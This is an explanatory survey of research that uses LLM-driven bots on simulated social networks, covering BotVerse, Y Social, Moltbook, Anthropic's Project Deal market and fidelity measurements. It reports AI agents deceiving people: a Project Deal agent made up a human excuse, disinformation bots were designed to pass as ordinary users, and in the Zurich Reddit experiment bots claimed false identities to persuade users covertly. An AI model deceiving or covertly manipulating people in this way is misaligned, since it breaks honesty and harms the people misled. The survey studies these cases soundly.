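# LLM-driven bots on simulated social networks as a testbed for studying interacting AI agents

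## Simulated people, agent-only platforms and working AI agents

A simulated social network is software that works like X or Reddit, except that programs run every account. Researchers connect the accounts to a large language model and record what they post, like, follow and ignore. Most do this to learn about people, so they have the accounts play human users and hope that together the accounts will behave as a human crowd would. More recently, these networks have also attracted interest as a way to study AI systems themselves, which now post on networks of their own and bargain on behalf of their owners. Simulated networks seem convenient for studying how such systems behave in large numbers. The two uses require different evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other.

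### Language models, agents and personas

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the text so far, the software draws one, and the process repeats. After this first round of training, the model can only continue a text. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses and on human rankings of rival answers, until it does what a user asks. According to *From Tokens to Agents*, a guide to LLMs for researchers (Barolo, 2026), this second round has the side effect of making models agreeable, so simulated arguments on social media often drift towards consensus where real ones would not.

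An AI agent is an LLM connected to memory, tools or accounts so that it can act over many steps. The model only writes text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request that names a function and its inputs, such as a weather lookup for Vienna. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The same loop can operate a social media account if the functions are actions such as liking a post or following a user. A bot is an account whose posts and actions are chosen by a program, whether that program is an LLM or a short script.

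Researchers usually give each bot in a simulation a persona, which is a description of a person (age, politics, interests, tone) for the bot to play. A persona can be as short as one line about a 35-year-old conservative from Texas.

Agent-based models, which predate LLMs, are simulations in which many individual actors follow rules and group patterns arise from their interaction. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) gives the example of a flock of starlings, which moves as one body although no bird leads and each responds only to its neighbours. In a generative social simulation, LLMs replace the fixed rules and decide what the simulated people do and say. The word "agent" can be confusing here, because in the older literature it can mean nothing more than a coloured square on a grid.

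### Three settings

*BotVerse* (Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social network in which bots play people. It has 500 bots, 350 of them sceptical of disinformation and 150 assigned to spread it. The sample persona, "Alex89", is a 35-year-old man in Canada, liberal, agnostic and university-educated, who questions posts that seem exaggerated. He is clearly meant to stand in for a wary human reader. The simulation imports live posts from the real network Bluesky, so the bots respond to the day's news, but they interact only with each other. The malicious bots write false stories to fit current trends, like and repost them, and argue at length with doubters in the replies. The paper demonstrates the software and gives no figures for how far the false stories spread.

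Moltbook is a real website whose accounts do not simulate people. Matt Schlicht opened it in January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where, under the site's rules, only AI agents may post, comment and vote, while people may read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works on its owner's computer and can handle files and messaging apps. According to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), users create an OpenClaw agent and direct it to join. People disagree about how far the posts are the agents' own, since owners write their agents' instructions and can also dictate posts.

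In the remaining setting, agents do tasks for principals, the people or organisations they act for. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classified-ads market that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran for 69 of its employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then listed goods on the office messaging system, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals without checking back with the employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the actual goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, so a bad bargain cost somebody money.

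The same model can be used in all three settings, and its habits carry over. One agent in the Anthropic market, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog, apologised for a slow reply and invented the excuse that it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human online, which was not part of its task.

### From Schelling's neighbourhoods to Moltbook

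Histories of agent-based modelling usually start with the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Models of Segregation* (1969) described a simulation in which the members of two groups spread themselves over an area according to their preferences about who lives nearby. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) is the better-known account. In the usual version, each actor sits on one square of a grid and looks at the eight squares around it. If every actor wants at least a third of its neighbours to belong to its own group, an actor with only one such neighbour out of six moves to an empty square where the condition holds. The move changes the proportions for its old and new neighbours, some of whom then move too, and this process can produce sharply divided neighbourhoods even when preferences are mild.

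The model is therefore a reason not to infer individuals' motives from the pattern of the group. It cannot show that real cities became segregated in this way. Larooij and Törnberg note that it leaves out structural racism and red-lining (refusing loans to whole districts). They also note that an agent-based model shows at most that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, and several other mechanisms might produce it too.

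The method grew through the 1990s and early 2000s, then stalled after 2010. Critics complained that modellers made up the rules, and digital records of real behaviour gave social scientists firmer evidence. LLMs revived the field because they seemed to supply ready-made realistic actors. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) put 25 LLM-driven characters in a small game town called Smallville, each with a one-paragraph description of their job and relationships. The researchers gave one character the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the characters passed on invitations, asked each other out, and turned up together at the right time, without anyone having scripted the sequence.

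Park and colleagues aimed to make their characters believable, and compared them to animated Disney figures. They also note that describing such agents as "going" somewhere is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency. The same applies to describing agents as "bargaining" or "arguing".

Simulations then grew larger. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) can imitate either X or Reddit and was run with up to a million bots. *SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that draws on a pool of ten million real users. All of these simulations still modelled people. Moltbook differed in kind as well as size, although an earlier AI-only network, Chirper.ai, had already gathered about 65,000 agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) puts Moltbook at roughly 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its opening, but *Collective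 Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) counts only about 185,000 active ones. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026.

### From bots to people, and from bots to other agents

Suppose a false story spreads quickly through a simulated network. This might suggest that it would also spread quickly among the users of X. That conclusion depends on human fidelity, which is how closely the bots reproduce measured human behaviour. The result might also suggest that a company's AI agents would pass the story on to each other while doing their work. That conclusion depends on transfer, which means that a result found in the testbed (the controlled environment) also holds in the target system (the real system the result is meant to be about). For this second conclusion, the target is a multi-agent deployment, in which several AI agents do real work in a shared environment, and it does not matter whether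 the bots resemble people.

The two inferences are easy to confuse because they start from the same transcripts and the word "realistic" fits both. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes how reports that agents on Moltbook had set up governments, token economies and even a religion encouraged the belief that role-playing agents were converging on human behaviour. But Moltbook does not ask its agents to play people. If the reports are accurate, they are evidence about how AI agents behave with one another, and only indirect evidence about anything else.

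A bot can imitate a person accurately without showing how a working AI agent will behave. For example, a firm that wants to know how its purchasing agents will bargain with its suppliers' agents would not find out from a bot that perfectly imitates an angry voter. A purchasing agent has a budget, a counterpart and instructions to fulfil, and imitating a voter doesn't test how an agent handles them.

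Anthropic's market gives some reason to think the gap is real. The agents were good at adopting a requested style. One employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent played the part thoroughly. Yet instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether goods sold or at what price, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that the aggressive sellers had set. The choice of model did affect prices. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did, with the same buyer and seller. A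 researcher who studied only how well the agents kept to a requested style would have missed this effect. However, the experiment was a pilot, and the participants were volunteers from a single company.

Findings from simulated social networks can also apply to other AI agents when the bots don't behave like people. Yang and colleagues used bots to repeat a known experiment on herding, in which comments start out with one like, one dislike or neither, and later readers vote on them. Human readers tended to vote a comment with an early dislike back up, while the bots tended to add more dislikes. That is a defect in a model of Reddit users, but it would be a useful warning for a shopping site that let AI agents built on the same LLM rate its sellers. The bots' behavior would probably be a better first guess about those agents than the human result, though Yang and colleagues didn't test such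 a site.

Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook also differ from people in that they hardly adapt to those they interact with. This makes them a poor model of human conversation, but possibly a good source of hypotheses about other populations of agents.

### Why use a social network

Simulated social networks appeal to researchers partly because they can keep detailed records of behaviour. Yang and colleagues' simulator keeps a table of every action each account has taken, alongside tables of posts, comments and follows. The bots choose from 21 actions, such as reposting, muting or doing nothing, so a researcher can count behaviour without having to interpret it. Another advantage is that LLMs' training text includes a good deal of social media.

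Social networks also provide data on human behavior, which researchers can use to measure how bots differ from people. Yang and colleagues compared their simulation with 198 real cases of a post spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users, and with the published herding experiment. Such comparisons test only how closely bots match people. Testing whether findings transfer to working AI agents requires records of agents at work, like those from the Anthropic market.

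Researchers can also restart a simulated population with one thing changed, which nobody can do with X. They can read the record of Moltbook, but they can't restart that site either. Yang and colleagues asked the same 196 bots for their opinions when they were alone and again when they were among roughly 10,000 and 100,000 others. Researchers also need to repeat runs because the software draws each token by chance, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. Each run takes fairly little computing. The million-bot run took 24 graphics processors and less than a week.

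Finally, experiments on a sealed network don't put real users at risk. Barolo observes that testing a new recommendation algorithm or moderation policy on a live platform can harm its users and runs into ethical and legal limits. Live tests of disinformation are even harder to justify, because they would deceive people who never agreed to take part. Allegrini and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping BotVerse's bots apart from real accounts.

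This convenience depends on software the researchers wrote themselves. They decide which posts each bot sees, when it becomes active and what it can do next. Li and Tao argue that these choices can dominate the outcome, so what looks like the bots' social behaviour may result from the feed or the schedule.

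## How a bot-populated copy of a social network works

Every bot in a simulated social network repeats the same cycle. The software activates the bot and sends the LLM a prompt containing the bot's persona, a few of its memories and some posts. The LLM's answer becomes a post, a reply or a like. The software adds the result to the network and shows it to other bots on their own turns. Simulators differ mainly in how they carry out these steps and in what outside input they allow.

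### One bot's turn

Allegrini and colleagues made BotVerse event-driven, so a bot acts when something in the network triggers it or when an action scheduled by the software falls due. Many other simulators move time forward in equal steps and let a batch of bots act in each one. Each BotVerse bot follows a sequence such as post, wait, reply, and the software draws the timing from distributions meant to imitate people, who act in bursts and keep a daily rhythm. Alex89, the wary Canadian persona, might reply three times in ten minutes one evening and then do nothing until morning.

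Before the bot Alex89 writes, the software samples live Bluesky posts. It then builds a prompt from the bot's persona and the remembered posts, and the LLM writes the reply. If a post includes a picture, the LLM also writes a description, and an image generator creates the picture from it.

The reply goes into a database that holds the state of all the bots. Other bots may then like the reply, repost it or argue with it. Researchers can watch individual accounts or the whole network on a web page.

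The order of turns can affect what a bot sees. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes a Reddit-like simulator in which a scheduler picks some of the bots each simulated day. Each selected bot reads from and writes to a shared database until it reaches its action limit or chooses to stop. It may see replies and votes that other bots added moments earlier, so two bots with the same persona can see different content on the same day. Over 25 simulated days, the bots wrote 29,945 posts and 81,264 replies.

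BotVerse is designed to give its bots human-like timing, but nobody has yet shown that it does. Allegrini and colleagues report no comparison of the bots' timing, text or network shape with human data. They describe an architecture that supports thousands of bots at once and demonstrate it with 500.

### What the bot remembers

A prompt has limited room, so the software has to choose which past posts to put in it. BotVerse gives each post a score:

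S = α·recency + β·importance

Recency falls exponentially as a post gets older. Importance is the attention a post has received, which BotVerse estimates from its likes and reposts. The researcher sets the weights α and β.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the weights do. A post's recency starts at 1 and halves every six hours, and its importance is its number of likes and reposts divided by 100. Alex89 has room for one of two posts. The first is a six-hour-old notice about a bus strike with 10 likes and reposts, so its recency is 0.5 and its importance is 0.1. The second is an 18-hour-old false story about poisoned tap water with 80 likes and reposts, so its recency is 0.125 and its importance is 0.8.

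| Weights | Bus strike | Tap water | Alex89 remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42 | 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 | the bus strike |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.8 | 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 | 0.025 + 0.64 = 0.665 | the tap water story |

If the two weights add up to 1, the posts swap places at an α of about 0.65. The order can also reverse over time with the weights unchanged. Twelve hours later, both recency values have shrunk to a quarter, while the likes remain. With α at 0.8, the bus strike now scores 0.12 and the tap water story 0.185. Popular posts therefore tend to outlast fresh ones under this rule.

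If all 150 of BotVerse's malicious bots like the same false story, it has 150 likes before any sceptical bot has read it. A large β, the weight on likes, will then keep the story in the sceptics' memories whether or not they "believe" it. A disinformation researcher who found that false stories linger would have to check how much of the effect came from the formula. One way would be to vary the weights, which Allegrini and colleagues suggest doing to study collective attention, but they give neither the values they used nor the scale on which they count likes. The formula also has no term for a post's relevance to the bot's interests or current conversation.

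### The cycle in symbols

Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, offer a notation that fits most of these simulators. Each user has a state, a, which sums up the discussions they have been part of so far. Three functions then turn one moment, t, into the next:

- The feed function r takes the messages that others have sent and returns what the user is shown: feed(t) = r(messages(t)). It can filter, rank or label messages, or add advertisements.
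- The update u changes the user's state in the light of that feed: a(t+1) = u(a(t), feed(t)).
- The behaviour b turns the new state into the user's next messages: messages(t+1) = b(a(t+1)).

Each user has their own u and b, and r can be personal too. An outcome measure q maps a stretch of the resulting discussion to a number, such as the amount of hate speech in it. In BotVerse, Alex89's state is its persona and memories, the scoring rule is part of u, and b combines the action sequence with the LLM. The demonstration does not report a q.

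*twony* (Münker and Rettinger, 2025) presents a small simulator that runs in a web browser, with one feed for all its bots. The user can sort the feed to put either the newest or the most emotional posts first. When a bot replies, the software picks a post at random from those near the top, so the sorting affects which posts get replies. In the notation above, switching the order changes r and leaves u and b the same. If repeated runs with the emotional feed produced angrier discussions, the feed would be the likely cause, at least among these bots. Münker and Rettinger say the simulator shows that emotional ranking can make discussions more emotional, but they publish no measurements and call it a demonstration tool.

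To apply such a result to people, a researcher also needs to know how closely the simulated b and r match the real ones. Münker and colleagues therefore define one error for the difference between the messages b predicts and those the real user wrote, and another for the difference between the feed r predicts and the one the user saw. They want researchers to publish both errors with any value of q, as a kind of confidence score. Their own tests covered only b, one message at a time, and their imitations of users were much better in English than in German. They define no error for the update u because nobody can observe a person's state directly, so a mistake in u can be detected only if it changes what the bot writes.

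### Stateful server, stateless model

*Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among three programs. A server stores the accounts, posts and follows, and computes the feeds. An LLM service answers prompts. The client advances the simulation's clock, decides which bots act and carries requests between the other two.

The server keeps a record of everything that has happened, but the LLM starts from nothing at each call, so the client has to paste a conversation into the prompt if a bot is to continue it. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) used Y Social to imitate a technology forum on Voat, a defunct rival to Reddit, and gave their bots no memory beyond what the server supplied. A bot that opened a thread saw at most three earlier contributions. Two bots could argue one day and have no memory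 of it the next, which may help explain why they found fewer repeated interactions in the simulation than on the real forum. BotVerse also stores its bots' memories in a database outside the LLM, but it has a rule for retrieving old posts.

Y Social runs in rounds of one simulated hour. In each round, the client activates a set share of the bots, chosen at random. Rossetti and colleagues took each hour's share from a year of Bluesky data covering 80% of its users. If the share for 9 p.m. were 5%, for example, the client would activate 50 out of 1,000 bots.

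An active bot next receives a menu of actions: share a news item, post, comment, reply to a mention, repost news, read, search or do nothing. The published prompt for this choice is "Select a word randomly from the following list and write it." The persona appears above this instruction and may influence the answer. But if a simulated conservative comments more often than a simulated liberal, that is weak evidence about how conservatives behave, because the LLM was told to pick a word at random, not to choose what the persona would do.

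The persona has more influence once the bot's action has been chosen. When a bot reads, the server draws up a shortlist of posts and the client picks one at random. The LLM answers yes, no or neutral when prompted on whether it likes the post, and the client records a like, a dislike or nothing. Depending on the answer, a further prompt has the LLM decide whether to follow or unfollow the author. The prompt for comments includes the earlier part of the thread and instructs the LLM to avoid excessive politeness, in an attempt to counter LLMs' agreeableness.

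To make some bots more active than others, Tomašević and colleagues give each bot a budget of one to ten actions per round, with the probability of a budget of k proportional to k to the power of −2.5. About three quarters of the bots get one action, and roughly one in 400 gets ten. The result is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few bots get a large share of the actions, much as a few users write most of the posts on a real forum. Because the researchers built in this inequality, finding it in the output would not be a discovery about LLMs.

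Rossetti and colleagues demonstrated Y Social with 1,000 bots discussing politics, and added ten more each day for 100 days. A few posts drew hundreds of comments while most drew hardly any, as is common on real platforms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) object in *TeleTwin* that this case study describes the simulation but never compares it with data from the platform it copies.

### Recorded posts, live posts and real software

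BotVerse's live stream is one of several ways to give bots something to talk about. Y Social can read news sites through more than 600 RSS feeds, machine-readable lists of new articles. Tomašević and colleagues replaced these feeds with a fixed catalogue of 1,000 links from the original Voat forum to keep the discussions on that forum's subjects.

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BotSim*, went further and replayed a year of Reddit activity. They collected posts and comments by 1,907 human accounts in six news forums and added 1,000 LLM-driven bots, which were to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics while passing for ordinary users. The bots could comment on a recorded post as though they had been there at the time, but its author had stopped writing months earlier and couldn't reply. This hardly mattered, because the researchers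 wanted a dataset for testing programs that detect bots, and replay let them know for certain which accounts were bots.

Replay also gives every run the same input. A live stream is different each day, so if a researcher changes the feed between a Monday run and a Tuesday run, the news has changed as well. To compare the two feeds fairly, the researcher could run them side by side on the same stream, or save Monday's posts and replay them. Live posts are more useful for studying how bots handle events that occurred after the LLM's training.

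Researchers can also run real social media software without real users. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) set up their own server for Mastodon, an open-source network similar to X, and gave its blank accounts to bots. The bots play residents of Storhampton, an invented town about to elect a mayor. Each bot opens the Mastodon app at five random times a day, and has an additional 15% chance of opening it in every half-hour step. It then reads its feed and chooses an action. The researchers polled every bot at every step, which would be impossible in a real town.

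In the runs with 20 bots, one candidate's early lead shrank quickly when a single bot had the goal of helping his rival by dishonest means. With 100 bots, one such bot made little difference. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that the larger population diluted its influence, although they compared only a few runs. Simulating a day with 20 bots cost about $10 and took under two and a half hours. The buttons and feeds are authentic because the simulation uses Mastodon's own software, but LLMs play all the readers and voters in Storhampton.

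### Live posts come in, but replies don't go out

BotVerse's connection to Bluesky runs in one direction only, because the bots' replies stay on the researchers' machines.

Suppose the power fails in Toronto at noon and people on Bluesky post about it. A malicious bot in BotVerse picks up the subject and claims the government cut the power to stop a protest. Other bots repost the story, and Alex89 questions it. At two o'clock a new batch of Bluesky posts arrives in BotVerse. None of them mentions the story, because nobody on Bluesky has seen it. Real users can't respond to the story in the simulation, whereas on the real network an engineer from the power company might have corrected it within minutes, or a politician might have repeated it to a million followers.

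In Münker and colleagues' notation, the real users have their own states, updates and behaviour, but the bots' messages never appear in their feeds. What the users post at two o'clock depends on the power cut and on one another. Modellers call such posts exogenous input because they affect the simulation but are not affected by it.

BotVerse therefore can't show whether real people would believe the story, ignore it, mock it or report the account that posted it. It also can't show whether a correction would spread as far as the story did, whether the platform would remove the bots, or whether a newspaper would cover the story and change the next day's news. Researchers can add bots that play engineers, moderators and journalists, but the results then depend on how well those bots imitate people, which fresh news from Bluesky doesn't improve.

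One-way input is less of a problem when the question is how a population responds to outside events. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, that post about the wars in the Middle East. Each bot plays one channel and receives news headlines and messages from other channels as outside input. The researchers set up the bots with data from March to May 2025 and compared the results with the real channels' posts from June to August, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. Simulated and real daily activity had a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for statistical baselines, although the bots focused too much on the conflict and forwarded too many messages. This test works because the outside events would have happened almost regardless of what the channels posted, so it wouldn't work for a false story whose effect depends on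 how people outside the simulation react.

Leaving out the news altogether also causes problems. Münker and Rettinger note that *twony* has no breaking events, which may make its discussions artificially stable.

### Why researchers keep the bots isolated

Releasing bots among real users is the most direct way to find out how they would respond. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their bots posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success in "deltas", the symbol users award to comments that change their view. They did not disclose that an AI was writing. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics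 concerns* (2025) lists some of the identities the accounts claimed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum forbids undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*), but its advice was not binding. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands. The university formally warned the principal investigator, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

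The researchers argued that earlier studies of AI persuasion had taken place in artificial settings, often with paid participants, and that people behave differently when they know someone may be trying to persuade them. Their point about the evidence was fair, whatever one thinks of their methods. Their experiment also provoked a kind of reaction that BotVerse cannot produce. Within two weeks, 21 of the 34 accounts they started with had been shadow-banned, which hides an account's posts from everyone else. A simulation without moderation would have let all 34 keep posting.

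But the people who argued with the bots had not agreed to take part, and some may have confided in a bot whose story of trauma was made up. Running the bots on an isolated copy of the network prevents this, and it also means that members of a real forum don't have to wonder which users are human. However, researchers then can't observe the human reactions they may have wanted to study.

Researchers can measure how real people react to hidden persuasion without entering a community that forbids it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. These conversations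 were private, so they don't show how a crowd on a social network would respond.

An isolated simulation still raises one ethical question, because the posts that feed it come from real people. Münker and colleagues trained their models on public X posts by people who had not explicitly consented to being imitated. Such a model could be used to fabricate posts in a real person's style, so they decided not to publish the posts or the models of individual users.

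## How closely bots reproduce what individual users write

One way to test a bot is to hide a message that a real user wrote, have the bot write its own version, and compare the two. Bots given only a short persona of the user do badly on this test. Further training on real replies makes them sound much more like social media users, but the content of their messages still often differs from the user's.

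### Posts and replies on X

Münker and colleagues collected political posts made on X in the first half of 2023. They had about 930,000 English and 155,000 German posts by members of the two countries' national parliaments, and 17.8 million English and 185,000 German replies by ordinary users. They dropped retweets, posts with links and very short posts, and kept only the most active users, so their results provide little evidence about people who rarely write.

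The researchers gave two tasks to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model made by Meta. To imitate a politician, the model received a name, a party and a topic. To imitate an ordinary user, it received some posts the user had replied to, the user's replies, and a new post to reply to. The researchers compared prompting, which provides this information only in the model's input, with fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on real posts and replies.

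The researchers used several measures to compare the bot's text with the real one. BLEU measures how many of the bot's words and short phrases also occur in the real text, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact copy. The length ratio is the length of the bot's text divided by the length of the real one. For the embedding distance, a second model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The distance is how far apart the two lists are. Each cell below gives the score for prompting first, then for fine-tuning.

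| Task | BLEU | Length ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 → 0.085 | 1.63 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.46 |
| English replies | 0.019 → 0.239 | 1.32 → 0.92 | 2.01 → 1.43 |
| German posts | 0.009 → 0.025 | 1.14 → 1.02 | 2.53 → 1.50 |
| German replies | 0.005 → 0.021 | 1.96 → 0.79 | 3.86 → 2.89 |

Fine-tuning helped English replies most. It also raised the correlation between their sentiment and that of the real replies from 0.39 to 0.59. The wording of German replies hardly improved, with a BLEU score of 0.021 and a standard deviation of 0.031 over ten repetitions of the test.

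Word overlap is a crude measure of whether a bot's reply means the same thing as the user's. Suppose a user tells a senator, "You'll never get this through the Senate." If the bot writes "You'll definitely get this through the Senate," its reply shares six of its seven words with the real one but means the opposite. "No chance this passes" makes the user's point but shares only one word. Embedding distance is better at recognizing paraphrases, although two replies on the same subject can be close even when they disagree.

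Both measures also compare the bot's reply with the single reply the user wrote. The same user might have written something else an hour later, so even a perfect imitator would not get a perfect score. Münker and colleagues don't estimate what score it would get, so it is easier to rank the bots than to judge how good any of them is.

### Predicting whether a user replies

People don't reply to most of what they read, so a realistic bot also has to reply selectively. Münker and colleagues trained a separate program for this, built on a language model that reads tweets but doesn't write them. It takes a user's history and a new post, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the user is to reply. They evaluated it with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted replies that happened) with recall (the share of actual replies that the program predicted). F1 was 0.972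 in English (0.978 in their preprint) and 0.703 in German.

The near-perfect English score comes from a test in which the user had answered half of the 1,000 posts, a far larger share than in a real feed. Suppose a user reads 10,000 posts and replies to 100 of them. At the error rates of the English test, the program would correctly predict 97 of those replies, but it would also predict 277 that the user never wrote. About a quarter of the replies it predicted would be real, and a bot that followed its predictions would reply nearly four times as often as the person. At the German error rates, the bot would write more than 3,700 replies, 78 of them to posts that the person answered. The designers could have the bot reply only when the program's score for a post is very high. The bot would then miss more real replies, and Münker and colleagues don't report how well this approach works.

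The unanswered posts in the test may also have been unusually easy to recognise. The researchers assumed that users had chosen to ignore any post in the collection they hadn't answered, but many had probably never seen it. It is easy to guess that someone who only argues about abortion will not answer a post about farm subsidies. A live feed selects posts to suit the user, so the ones they ignore resemble the ones they answer.

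LLMs do much worse at such predictions without special training. In *SoMe*, Xue, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models tools for looking up users' profiles and earlier posts, then asked how a given user would interact with a given post. Across the 3,000 questions, the best model, Qwen3-32B, answered 67% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 55% correctly.

LLMs that read a live feed also seem to react too readily. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), LLM-driven accounts read real posts on X, and their prompt encouraged them to engage with at least one in five. They engaged with about 63%, mostly by opening the replies and seldom by liking posts. There is no matching figure for people, but the result suggests that researchers can only loosely control how active a bot is with a sentence in its prompt.

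### Persona descriptions and past replies

Most simulators describe the user to the model, as BotVerse does with Alex89. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a description works as well as examples of the user's writing. The researchers had three models with about eight billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral) predict a user's latest comment on X, in English or German, or on the website of the Luxembourgish broadcaster RTL. For each language, they fine-tuned the models on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others.

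A much larger LLM wrote each user's biography from their earlier comments, so the biography was based on better information than a typical persona. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 in English, before and after fine-tuning. Embedding distance here runs from 0 to 2, a different scale from the one above.

| What the model knew about the user | Length ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
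| Nothing | 4.42 → 1.00 | 0.615 → 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.91 → 0.94 | 0.513 → 0.407 |
| Up to 29 past replies | 1.12 → 1.09 | 0.428 → 0.399 |
| Both | 1.11 → 0.96 | 0.420 → 0.397 |

With only a biography and no fine-tuning, the model wrote replies nearly five times too long. Giving it past replies mostly fixed this, because they showed what a reply on X looks like. The biography added little once the model had past replies.

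Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model mostly about replies in general. Without any information about the user, a fine-tuned model produced replies about as far from the real ones (a distance of 0.418) as an untuned model given both the user's biography and past replies (0.420). Adding information about the user lowered the fine-tuned model's distance only to 0.397. A group of such bots could therefore sound realistic as a whole while differing from one another less than real users do. Giving the model more past replies might help, since word-overlap scores were still rising at 29.

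Schwager and colleagues' published examples also show that embedding distance can give odd results. When a user complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real reply was "Story of my life." The untuned bot's reply, "That is annoying," was at a distance of 0.22 from the real one, and the fine-tuned bot's reply, "You should be grateful you have a job," was at 0.58. Here the larger distance reflected a change from sympathy to reproach. But two nearly identical condolences were 0.16 apart, while "LOL" and "LOL the Moon???" were only 0.13 apart.

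In Schwager and colleagues' German test, fine-tuning raised Llama's BLEU from 0.065 to 0.095, higher than the 0.083 it reached in English. This makes it less likely that German itself caused the poor German replies in Münker and colleagues' test. Münker and colleagues suggest that LLMs see less German in training, but they also had almost a hundred times as many English replies as German ones, whereas Schwager and colleagues trained on equal numbers of users in each language. However, the German replies in Schwager and colleagues' test were further from the real ones in meaning than the English replies were, and fine-tuning barely changed that. The two German collections also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

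English BLEU scores also differ between the two experiments, at 0.239 and 0.083. One possible reason is that Schwager and colleagues tested only on users the model had never seen, while Münker and colleagues say that their test messages were new to the model but don't say whether their test users were. A model trained on a user's other replies can pick up that person's stock phrases.

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning corrected the length of the generated comments but moved their meaning further from what individual readers wrote. Llama's embedding distance rose from 0.579 to 0.605.

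### Why chat models sound polite and alike

The second round of training, instruction tuning, makes LLMs' replies more alike as well as more agreeable. Suppose that of 100 people who answer a politician's post about taxes, 40 insult her, 30 make a joke, 20 cheer and 10 offer an argument. Before instruction tuning, a model trained on such threads would produce roughly this mixture. But people who rank answers for an assistant nearly always prefer the argument to the insult, so the tuning makes arguments more likely and insults less likely. Afterwards, 100 bots may all write sensible arguments, which are more polite and much less varied than the human replies.

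*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a guide to designing these simulations, makes the same point about pleasantness but says there is only limited evidence that instruction tuning reduces variety. Its experiments therefore mainly use models without instruction tuning. Fine-tuning these models on social media data raised their average score on SimBench, a test of how well LLMs simulate human behaviour, although a model that was already strong did not improve.

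Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, found that LLM bots can be much blander than real users by default. They had GPT-4.1-mini write 77,037 posts as 45,745 fans and critics of the winner of an invented song contest, and compared these with statistics on about 200 million real X accounts, both human and automated. People used an average of 0.09 abusive words per post and the older kind of bot 0.13, but the LLM bots used only 0.001. Negative words averaged 1.59 for people and 0.01 for the LLM bots. The LLM bots also used four times as many hashtags as people, though their prompt had asked for hashtags.

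Better prompts narrowed the gap between bots and humans. When Ng and Carley added an example of an abusive post, abusive words rose to 0.10 per post, close to the human figure. Examples of negative posts raised negative words only to 0.58. The comparison has weaknesses. The bots wrote about one invented event, while the human posts covered all kinds of topics, and the researchers used a setting that makes the model's output as predictable as possible.

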